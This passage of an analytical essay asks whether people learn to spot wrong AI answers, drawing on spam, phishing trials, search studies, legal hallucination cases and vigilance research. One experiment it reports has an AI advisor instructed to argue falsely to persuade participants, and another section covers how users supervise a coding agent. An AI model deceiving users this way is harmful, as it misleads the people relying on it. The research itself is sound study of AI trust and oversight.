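**Motive** is a more misleading cue. If the greatest danger from other people is that they will lie for their own benefit, listeners will watch for someone who has something to gain. A chatbot gains nothing by inventing a drug fact, so its mistake looks more believable. Its developer does have an interest in pleasing users, but the chatbot's answers don't look like a sales pitch. Kubsch cites research in which people preferred an agreeable model and trusted it more. People have little reason to suspect a speaker who repeats their own opinion.

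The optimists have a better case on **reputation** than Kubsch allows. AI companies can lose customers over errors, and people can learn more about a chatbot they consult every day than about a doctor they see twice a year. But this record covers the whole system, and a user has to judge one answer. Fifty correct recipes are little evidence that a chatbot knows about drugs. The record also goes out of date quickly, because a new version can arrive within months and experience with the old one may not apply.

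Tone has lost most of its value as a sign of accuracy. A person who is always certain and often wrong eventually loses credibility. Kubsch cites an experiment in which people preferred a confident source until they learned it had made an error, then switched to one whose confidence matched its accuracy. A language model can produce a confident tone without that consequence. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that finished answers often show no trace of uncertainty or conflicting evidence. A developer could make tone useful again by training a model to hedge only where it is likely to be wrong, but users would need to see many outcomes before they could know that the hedging tracked accuracy.

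### What optimists should expect to find

If people do adapt to AI as they adapt to each other, several things should be true:

- Experienced users should show better discrimination than new ones, and not just more blanket distrust.
- After catching an AI in an error, people should become more careful about similar questions and go on accepting its answers where it does well. Experiments that expose people to repeated errors can test this.
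- People should do best on subjects they know and where they soon learn the outcome. Pessimists expect this too, so the more telling test is whether people notice when a question is beyond them and then ask someone else or hold off.
- Professionals should catch more errors than ordinary users within their own field. Hired judges should improve if somebody tells them which of their verdicts were wrong.
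- People should have become better at resisting spam and misleading search results through their own judgment, and not just because companies built better filters.
- As AI errors become rarer, people should not relax so much that they accept more of them in total. This is the hardest prediction for the theory, because a vigilant person is supposed to trust a source that is nearly always right.

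## Did people learn to resist spam and misleading search results?

Spam and web search are the usual examples of people growing wary of a technology that has misled them. Few email users now send money to a stranger who promises them an inheritance. This could be because people have become better at judging mail, or because filters stop more of the bad mail from reaching them. If better judgment explains most of the change, AI users might learn to judge answers better too, but if filters explain most of it, AI users would need something that works like a filter.

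### How email got rid of most spam

In 1978 a marketing manager at Digital Equipment Corporation emailed an advertisement for the company's computers to several hundred users of the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. Sending such messages cost almost nothing, so spam grew along with email. By the late 2000s, spam made up more than 80% of all email, according to most industry estimates.

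One early defense was the blocklist, a shared list of internet addresses that send spam. A mail server that uses the list refuses messages from those addresses before anyone sees them. Statistical filters became popular after the programmer Paul Graham described a simple version in 2002.

A Bayesian filter takes messages that people have marked as spam or ordinary mail and counts how often each word appears in each group. If half of all incoming mail is spam, and "refinance" appears in 5% of spam but only 0.1% of ordinary mail, a message containing the word is 50 times as likely to be spam as not. If "meeting" appears in 1% of spam and 10% of ordinary mail, it lowers the odds of spam by a factor of ten. A message with both words has odds of 5 to 1, or an 83% chance of being spam. The calculation treats words as independent, which is false but works well enough. Most filters let a message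 like this through, because losing a real message usually does more harm than seeing an advertisement.

Spammers responded by misspelling words and forging senders' addresses. New authentication standards then made forgery harder. They let the owner of a domain, such as a bank, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, along with a key that other servers can use to verify the mail's digital signature.

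The law helped less. The US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 banned forged headers and deceptive subject lines, but it allowed unsolicited advertising, and much spam came from hijacked computers beyond the reach of American courts. Disconnecting the spammers' equipment could do more. In November 2008, two internet providers cut off McColo, a California hosting company whose servers controlled several networks of hijacked computers. Spam fell worldwide by at least half within days, although readers had not become any better at recognizing it. Spam volume recovered over the following months as spammers found other hosts.

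It is hard to say how much of the remaining protection came from readers themselves. In 2008, Chris Kanich and colleagues at the University of California tracked about 350 million pharmacy advertisements from one such network, of which receiving servers accepted only about 83 million. About 10,500 people visited the advertised site, a harmless copy that the researchers had built, and 28 tried to buy something. That is one visit for every 7,900 accepted messages. This low rate doesn't measure skepticism, because junk folders caught an unknown number of the accepted messages and many people who saw one probably had no interest in the product.

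Readers also helped by training the filters. Each time someone marks a message as junk, the mail provider gets another labeled example. It can use that example to filter the message for other people, so one alert reader can protect thousands of inattentive ones who never see it.

### Phishing as a test of readers

Phishing emails imitate a trustworthy sender to get the reader to click a link, reveal a password or install something harmful. Phishing emails that get past spam filters are a better test of readers' own judgment. The most detailed evidence comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), which analyzes an eight-month randomized trial at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organization.

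In 2023 the organization sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees about once a month, using ten different messages. It randomly divided the employees into five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link immediately saw a training page. The page was either static or interactive, and gave either general advice or advice about the email that had just fooled them. Employees in the fifth group who clicked saw only an error page.

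On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. Which email people received affected the click rate much more, as five of the ten emails show.

| Subject of the email | Untrained employees who clicked | Trained employees who clicked (range across the four groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
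| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training prevented about 17 clicks per 1,000 employees on a typical phishing email. An attacker who switched from the email about Outlook passwords to the one about vacation policy would get about 290 more clicks per 1,000 employees.

Every employee also had to take a yearly security course, but Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken it and whether they clicked. This comparison was not randomized and cannot show how people who had never taken such a course would have done, but it suggests that the course made no noticeable difference, even in the first month after people took it.

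The failures also extended beyond a few careless people. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. If each email's clicks had been spread randomly across employees, about 65% would have done so. Some people were clearly more careful than others, but hundreds who had avoided seven emails clicked on the eighth.

The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. In the interactive groups, employees who had completed a session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had not. Ho and colleagues think the lesson may have helped, because people who completed a static page showed no such advantage. But completing an interactive session required answering every question, while completing a static page required only a click at the bottom,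 so the employees who completed the interactive version may have been more conscientious to begin with.

The trial also counted only clicks on fake emails, so even the 1.7-point difference is ambiguous. Training may have made people better at telling phishing from real mail, or it may have made them click less on everything, including genuine messages.

Other research is mixed. In *Evaluating Organizational Phishing Awareness Training on an Enterprise Scale*, Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023) sent three simulated phishing emails to about 5,000 employees of an Israeli financial institution, and failure rates fell over time. Ho and colleagues object that the study had no true control group, so the later emails may have been easier to spot. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 organizations for a year, also supports continuous training, but it relies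 on correlations and regression models. Laboratory studies have also found larger benefits, among volunteers who sometimes spent 15 minutes on the material.

Randomized trials in real workplaces have been less encouraging. Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 corporate employees for 15 months and found that those who received training failed phishing tests more often than those who didn't. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit from training, but emails that only warned of consequences for future failures worked just as well, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the reminder.

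The researchers who ran the hospital trial recommend spending more on technical defenses, according to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*. One is a password manager that works only on the correct domain, so it won't fill in an employee's password on a fake login page, however convincing the page looks. Two-factor authentication limits the damage if the employee types the password in anyway.

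### Trust in the top result

Search engines filter out junk pages too, but users still have to choose among sources. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) tested how well college students made that choice by tracking their eyes as they looked for answers on Google. Some students saw the normal results, some saw the top two swapped, and some saw the whole page in reverse order. Students strongly favored links near the top, even when the descriptions beneath them were less relevant. Those shown worse results looked more carefully but still found the answer less often.

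*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) gives click counts for 22 Cornell students under the same three conditions. With the top two results swapped, independent judges considered the second result more relevant than the first in 36 cases. Students clicked only the first result in ten of these cases, only the second in seven, and neither in most of the rest. None of the students suspected that anyone had altered the results.

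The students did adjust somewhat. When the results were in reverse order, they read more of the page, and the average position of the link they clicked moved from 2.7 to 4.0. They could tell the results were poor without knowing why, because the descriptions didn't match what they were looking for.

A decade later, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, 2018). Position still affected where the students looked, but relevance now influenced their clicks more than position did. When the results were shown in reverse order, about half of first clicks went to the bottom link, which Google had ranked first.

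This is the best evidence in either precedent that users improved through their own judgment, but it is weak. Most of the students were studying library science or something similar, and may have taken courses on web searching. They also rated the results themselves after finishing each task, so they may have rated a link as relevant partly because they had chosen it. And a relevant page can still be wrong.

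### Learning to leave the page

Judging whether a website is trustworthy seems harder than judging whether it is relevant. Stanford researchers, writing in American Educator (2017), analyzed 7,804 responses from students in middle school, high school and college, and found "a stunning and dismaying consistency" in how poorly they reasoned about online information. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2019) then gave six exercises to a national sample of 3,446 high school students. According to the News Literacy Project's *Study*, these students did little better than the earlier ones. Both groups had grown up with the web, but years of using it every day evidently had not taught them to evaluate what they found there.

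Professional fact-checkers leave an unfamiliar site almost at once and open new tabs to find out who runs it, instead of studying the site for clues such as a professional design or an "About" page. Wineburg and McGrew (2017) recommend this method to everyone else in *Lateral Reading*. A reader who uses it to check a health institute with an impressive name may quickly learn that a supplement company funds the institute, which an hour on the institute's own pages might not reveal.

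Students can learn to read laterally. Digital Inquiry Group's *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* describes a study that assigned whole classrooms across an urban school district to either lateral reading lessons or a comparison group. Students who had the lessons became significantly better at judging credibility. According to *Lateral reading* (2021), earlier classroom teaching had also worked with students from middle school to college. These results are more encouraging than those of the phishing trials, perhaps because students in a classroom can't skip the lesson. The students were also asked to judge credibility, a prompt people don't get when they scroll through search results at home.

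Searching for more information can also backfire. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which people judged whether recent news articles were true, and compared their answers with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. In the first experiment, people encouraged to search online were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true than those who were not.

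In the second, people rated an article, searched, and then rated it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% switched to calling it true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it switched to calling it false. Waiting three to six months for fact-checks to appear made little difference.

The fifth experiment recorded people's search results. Searching increased belief in false stories mainly among people whose results included low-quality sources. Aslett and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", topics on which search engines find little credible material. Low-quality sites often copy each other's stories, so someone who searches for a distinctive phrase from one may find several others repeating the same claim. Searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality sources. Raising belief in both true and false stories is unlikely to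 help people tell them apart.

*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found the opposite. After 104 people had watched misleading videos about the pandemic, searching the internet lowered their ratings of the content's credibility from 2.2 to 1.9. Rebuttals of a widely shared video may be easier to find than rebuttals of an obscure article, which could explain the difference.

### When the answer comes first

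Google now often places an AI-written summary above its search results, with links to sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed 68,879 searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a source in the summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Google disputed the findings and said it had seen no significant drop in total traffic to websites, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*.

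Pew's comparison can't show that summaries caused the difference, because Google shows them more often for questions and long searches, which people may treat differently even without a summary. Pew also matched clicks to only the first three sources in each summary, so the 1% figure may be slightly low.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment that avoids the first problem. They recruited 1,065 people to install a browser extension, which removed the summaries from a random group's searches for two weeks. On searches that would normally produce a summary, people clicked through to outside websites 0.61 times per search without it and 0.38 times with it, a fall of 38%. The summaries also raised the share of searches with no such click from 54% to 72%. People who lost the summaries were just as satisfied with their searches, and almost nobody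 noticed the change.

People click on search results mainly to find an answer, so most of the missing clicks were probably not attempts to verify anything. But before summaries existed, people had to choose among sources to find an answer, and someone who opened two might notice that they disagreed. With a summary, users get an answer first, and comparing sources becomes a separate task, even though the sources are still a little further down the same page.

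### What carries over to AI answers

Readers can recognize most spam on sight, without buying the product, so both they and spam filters get plenty of clear examples. Readers can also tell that a page of search results is bad when nothing on it answers their question. Some AI failures are just as easy to see, such as code that won't run. But a false claim about a drug interaction looks like an answer, so it resembles the false news articles more than spam.

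Spam is repetitive because spammers make money by sending the same pitch to millions of people. A chatbot usually writes a new answer for each question, so its users see far fewer repeated patterns to learn from.

Central filtering did the most to protect email users from spam, but it is the hardest defense to copy for chatbots. A mail filter can use the sender's record, the wording of the message and reports from other people who received it. A chatbot's wrong answers come from the same sender as its right ones, usually in the same style, and often nobody else has received that exact answer. The filter's operator has no stake in the spam, whereas an AI company that screens its chatbot's answers is checking its own product. The company can still prevent many errors through better training, and in fields like programming, automated checks can replace some human approval. If AI use becomes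 safer the way email did, developers will deserve much of the credit.

The remaining advantage of search results is that they show rival sources side by side. AI answers could do the same if products showed where sources disagree instead of merging them into one paragraph. Links alone don't achieve this, since people rarely open them.

Still, people did learn real habits. In the hospital trial, emails about passwords and account logins, the most familiar kind of phishing, fooled fewer than 4% of employees even without the trial's training. Many people delete messages from strangers who offer them money, as Mercier's theory of open vigilance would predict. Some go further and never follow links in emails from their bank. They type the bank's address themselves, which protects them even from forgeries they can't detect.

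Blanket distrust works well against unsolicited mail because someone who ignores every offer from a stranger loses almost nothing. An AI user has asked for the answer and usually gets a correct one, so ignoring it usually means losing useful information. The bank rule is a better model because people who follow it go to a reliable source whenever the stakes are high, however convincing the message looks. The equivalent for the patient with two prescriptions would be to call a pharmacist before combining any medicines, whatever the chatbot says.

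## Do people learn which AI answers to distrust?

People can learn to distrust an AI that keeps misleading them, but mostly when someone tells them it was wrong. Even then, they learn how much to trust the AI overall, which helps little when it is usually right. People also use AI differently as they gain experience, but it is unclear whether they catch more of its errors.

### Five conversations with an advisor

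Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on how people's reliance on an advisor changes over repeated conversations. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. For example, they had to say which is smoother, a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth the same size. Each question had two possible answers, and most were difficult. Students in an earlier trial got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

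Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. It argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched. The instructions warned participants that the advisor might be wrong and asked them to think critically.

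In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, students switched 95% of the time if the advisor had been right on all four earlier questions and 61% if it had been wrong on all four. They had learned something from the feedback, but most still switched after the advisor had misled them four times in a row. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

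The students' distrust also seemed to depend on how sure they were of their own answers. Over the first four conversations, which covered questions they felt confident about, the share persuaded by the always-wrong advisor fell from 56% to 35%. It rose to 61% on the fifth question, where they had little confidence.

The second experiment was the same except that its 128 students never saw the correct answers. They switched about 90% of the time, whatever the advisor's record.

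The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made them harder to persuade by using as the fifth question the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the advisor always argued for a wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of students gave in to an advisor that had been helpful and 21% to one that had been unhelpful. Without feedback, 38% gave in to the helpful advisor and 48% to the unhelpful one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

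| Experiment | Feedback | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure of the fifth answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: unsure of the fifth answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: sure of the fifth answer, and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: sure of the fifth answer, and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |

The percentages show how many participants adopted the AI advisor's answer to the fifth question after a conversation.

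### Trusting the advisor or trusting the answer

The 67% figure is encouraging but also worrying, because those students had learned that their advisor was reliable and followed it even when that meant giving up a correct answer they had felt almost certain about. Feedback protected people from the bad advisor, but it also made them more vulnerable to the good advisor's first error. Without feedback, only 38% of students with the good advisor made that mistake.

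This happened because the students had learned to rate the advisor as a whole. That is enough if an advisor is always right or always wrong, but catching the occasional wrong answer from a chatbot that is usually right requires judging each answer. On the fifth question of the first experiment, students showed no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, accepting 76% of the advisor's right answers and 82% of its wrong ones.

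People were better at telling the AI's true claims from its false ones when they were more confident in their own view. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that when participants had been 90% confident in the opposite answer, the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. This fits the idea that people use what they already know to check a claim. But confidence was a poor guide to knowledge, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

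Resisting a bad argument did not make students warier of the advisor that had made it. In the third experiment, when the advisor disagreed with students who received no feedback, they accepted 81% of its true claims and 48% of its false ones over the first four conversations. So students whose advisor was always wrong rejected about half of its attempts to change their minds. Yet on the fifth question they were at least as likely to follow it as students whose advisor had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

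That counts against the prediction that people who catch an AI in an error will become more careful with it. They may not become more careful unless something confirms that the AI was wrong.

Even students who recognized a bad advisor sometimes followed it. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong advisor rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most followed it on the fifth question. Knowing the subject didn't seem to help either, since people who rated themselves as more expert were no harder to persuade. Those who said they liked effortful thinking were somewhat more resistant.

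### Hints and human advisors

Half of the students in the third experiment saw a one-line message that named an answer without giving reasons, instead of having a conversation. These hints changed 17% of minds on the fifth question, compared with 42% for conversations. But students learned whether to trust hints in much the same way as they did with conversations. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had been right and 6% followed one from a source that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Conversation made the advisor more persuasive, but there was no firm evidence that it helped people judge the advisor's reliability.

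The fourth experiment compared AI advisors with human ones. Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and had some of them act as advisors, arguing for an assigned answer. Others talked to GPT-5. All 263 people who received advice got feedback, and their advisors had been right either always or half the time.

Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisors 65% of the time. The AI's record also mattered more than the human advisors' records did. On the fifth question, 90% of people followed an AI that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, which are not clearly different.

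One likely reason is that the human advisors didn't know enough to argue well for correct answers. Even when defending the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One told a participant that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. A listener who hears an explanation like that may give the advisor little credit when the answer turns out to be correct.

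People also trusted the AI before they had any evidence that it was reliable. When it disagreed with them in the first conversation, they sided with it 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisors. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is then lost. If so, new users become wary only after seeing the AI fail, whereas the theory of epistemic vigilance might suggest that they start out wary and wait for evidence of competence.

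### How far these results carry

Real users might do better than the students for several reasons. In older studies that Jones and colleagues cite, people learned which advisors to trust without any feedback. In one of those studies, the advice was a date, such as the year the US Constitution was signed. An advisor who suggests 1450 is obviously ignorant, but advisors can't give an absurd answer when they are choosing between two plausible ones.

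People can also judge an advisor by whether it agrees with them on things they know. The experiments deliberately made this test nearly useless, because participants had been wrong on half of the questions they discussed and the advisor disagreed with them on half. In everyday life, most people are right about much more than half of what they feel certain of, so an AI's disagreement with them on those things is a better clue to its reliability.

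The students also earned nothing for being right, and five short conversations in one sitting are very different from months of use. Their advisor had instructions to mislead them and argued as well as it could for a wrong answer. A chatbot that is wrong by accident may argue less skillfully, or back down when the user objects.

But the setup also made it easier in some ways to learn distrust. An advisor that is always wrong should be easier to spot than one that is wrong one time in twenty, yet students without feedback didn't become warier of it. The feedback groups got instant, authoritative corrections, which are much better than what most users get.

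### Dependence and the verification bottleneck

Long-term users might still learn skills that people can't pick up in five conversations. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, showed AI-generated health information next to the source text to 338 participants who already depended on AI to different degrees. They randomly varied whether the AI's version was correct. Participants trusted correct information more than incorrect information, but this gap in trust was about 0.4 points smaller for each extra point on the scale of dependence on AI.

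If heavy use made people better judges, as optimists expect, we would see the opposite. This is particularly discouraging because the answers were easy to check, with the source on the screen.

*Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* was a randomized experiment, but it did not randomize dependence on AI. Ahmed and colleagues measured this "learned dependency" with a questionnaire. Dependence may have weakened people's judgment, but people who struggle to evaluate health information may also have more reason to depend on AI. The researchers also measured trust, not whether people would have acted on the information.

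Following people over time could help separate these explanations. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university institute three times over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Participants also worked on four math problems, ranging from a simple percentage to an optimization problem, and could use ChatGPT. The share of correct answers fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest.

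On the hardest problem, people's belief that their solution was correct exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. They were less confident that they could prove it, which suggests that some knew they hadn't really checked. Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in working with AI has moved from producing solutions to verifying them, which they call the verification bottleneck.

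The evidence for a change over time is very weak. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 volunteers, and some people left while others joined, so differences between surveys may just reflect different people. The researchers had no comparison group without AI and ran no statistical tests. The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because people make more mistakes on harder problems with or without AI. The published percentages for the three easier problems are possible with 21 people but not with 23, and the reverse is true for the hardest problem, so the percentages may not all describe the same group.

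### Experienced users of a coding agent

Software companies can observe far more people than these researchers could. Anthropic's Claude Code writes and runs code. At the time of the research, users had to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among those with about 750 sessions.

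But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn starts when the user gives an instruction and ends when Claude stops working.

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve every step, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something looks wrong. This may be better supervision, since it saves attention for the moments that need it. The permission requests may have been of little use anyway, because users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

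Another possible explanation is that experienced users check less, and that they interrupt more partly because they have turned on automatic approval. Someone who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing permission, without interrupting. Once that person turns on automatic approval, interrupting is the main way left to stop Claude. The interruption rate could then rise even if the user caught fewer mistakes overall.

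People also interrupt for reasons other than errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections 32% of the time, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time. If the 32% applies equally to new and experienced users, interruptions to supply context or corrections rose from about 1.6% of turns among new users to 2.9% among experienced ones, which still leaves the great majority of turns without any correction.

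Neither rate measures how well users can tell when Claude is going wrong. To measure that, Anthropic would need to know how often users stopped Claude when it was going wrong and how often they stopped it when it was doing fine. The people who reached 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start.

Data from Anthropic's own staff give some support to the optimistic reading. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People can reasonably step in less when the tool makes fewer mistakes. But in other companies' software that runs on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex, where errors are probably harder to find.

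Programmers also have an advantage over most users because bad code often fails when they run it. If anyone learns from experience to supervise AI well, programmers should.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers have had a very public warning about AI errors. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. Their brief relied on at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers filed what they said were copies, but ChatGPT had generated those too, according to Charlotin's online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*.

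The software developer Simon Willison wrote at the time that the story would spread widely and hopefully "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) admitted that he had "naively assumed" this. His post was about a database by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, who had by then found 116 cases in 12 countries, 20 of them from that month.

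The database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded it on October 12, 2026 and counted the US entries involving lawyers.

| Year | US entries involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to October 12 | 361 |

People who represented themselves accounted for another 885 US entries. They are ordinary users, and many have probably never heard of *Mata v. Avianca*. Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file, and they have had court orders, ethics opinions, training courses and the news stories on the subject.

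The number of recorded cases began to fall in 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin recorded 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had recorded 117 for the fourth quarter, though that count was incomplete. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI tools. If he is right, it looks more like what happened with spam than like lawyers growing warier, because the tools now produce fewer fakes for lawyers to miss.

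Courts may have contributed too. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports. Some lawyers have presumably also become more careful, but the counts can't separate these causes.

### Why the counts are not an error rate

Measuring how often lawyers accept invented citations would require knowing how many filings used AI and how many of those contained a fake. The database includes only the fakes that somebody caught and a court wrote about. Both AI use and detection have grown since 2023.

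*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Opposing lawyers also now have a financial reason to look for fake citations. An Illinois court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the firm that had found invented citations in their filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin started collecting cases only in April 2025 and has since built an automatic citation checker.

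Suppose lawyers file 10,000 briefs written with AI in one year, 1% contain an invented case, and courts expose a fifth of those. The database gains 20 entries. A few years later, lawyers file 100,000 such briefs in a year, only 0.4% contain an invented case, and courts expose three-fifths of those. The database gains 240 entries. New entries have risen twelvefold even though each brief is less likely to contain an invented case. With other numbers, the count could fall while the share of briefs containing invented cases rose.

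Error rates are easier to estimate in science, because papers list their references and computers can look them up. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It found that invented references rose sharply after researchers began using language models widely, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. The increase is not just a result of people looking harder, but it doesn't show that individual researchers have become more careless, since many more of them now use AI.

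Counts of invented citations also miss errors that are harder to find. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had since set aside, or conceded points the client didn't need to concede. An AI can also cite a real case for a claim the case doesn't support. A free lookup tool can show whether a case exists, but someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument. Lawyers could therefore stop citing invented cases and still accept more AI errors than before.

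Even without a rate, the lawyers' cases show that publicity does not get every lawyer to check AI answers. Looking up a citation takes a minute or two, so most of these lawyers could have checked but didn't. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analyzed 114 US cases up to October 2025 and found that about 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Many of the lawyers had not understood that AI could produce inaccurate results. Others may have known but had too much work and nobody to help.

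Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case, and courts criticized one of them in four cases within 30 days. That lawyer seems not to have learned even from punishment, though some of the filings may date from before the first reprimand. Most lawyers appeared only once, which may mean that they learned from the experience or just that they weren't caught again.

### When experience teaches

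People learn best from experience when they find out about an error soon, can see clearly that the AI was responsible, and bear the consequences themselves. The evidence is strongest for the first two conditions. In Jones and colleagues' study, participants learned when the correct answer, shown immediately after the conversation, settled who had been right. Without that answer, they saw no reason to change their opinion of the advisor.

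Legal work often meets neither condition. Opposing counsel may not expose a fake citation until weeks after the filing. A weak argument may never be recognized as weak, because a lawyer who loses can blame the judge, the facts or the client. In the meantime, the same AI may have helped with dozens of other filings that caused no trouble, each of which makes it seem more reliable.

There is less evidence on whether people learn better when they face consequences for their mistakes. Participants in the experiments learned from feedback even though they faced no penalty for mistakes. But people don't seem to learn very much from seeing others punished, judging by the number of lawyers who repeated the mistake in *Mata v. Avianca*. The penalties have also been fairly light. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers that Vaquill counted, 116 recorded a professional sanction, and the median court-ordered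 payment was $3,000. A lawyer who thinks the chance of getting caught is small may reasonably worry more about the next deadline than about a sanction.

A programmer whose new code crashes meets all three conditions within seconds and has to fix the code the same day. A person who goes to court without a lawyer and cites an invented case may face serious consequences and know exactly why, but may never go to court again and so never use the lesson.

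## Why do people check less as errors become rarer?

People check an AI less as it improves, partly because it is hard to keep paying attention to something that almost never goes wrong, and partly because checking a reliable tool often isn't worth the effort. Attention lapses even in people who are trying hard to catch errors, but someone who skips a check because the likely benefit is too small to justify the effort may be right to do so.

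### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this with a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in small steps, one per second. Twelve times every half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the person watching had to press a key. People missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter over the next hour and a half. Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for this decline in how well people detect rare events as a monitoring task goes on.

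In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) applied this research to people who supervise automated factories and cockpits. She concluded that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to watch for problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

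Bainbridge called such monitoring "humanly impossible", a stronger claim than Mackworth's results support. His observers still caught about three-quarters of the double jumps at the end of two hours. That detection rate may be good enough for some jobs, but not for one where a single miss would be disastrous.

Bainbridge also pointed out that when a company automates a decision because the computer makes it better or faster than the operator, even an attentive operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. A chatbot user who asks a question because they don't know the answer is in the same position. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to fix. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but a chatbot's error isn't obvious when the answer is fluent.

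Most chatbot users read an answer, use it and move on. Few spend half an hour watching for a mistake, so the vigilance decrement is more relevant to people who supervise an AI agent for hours or work through a long queue of AI-written code.

### Why people miss rare targets

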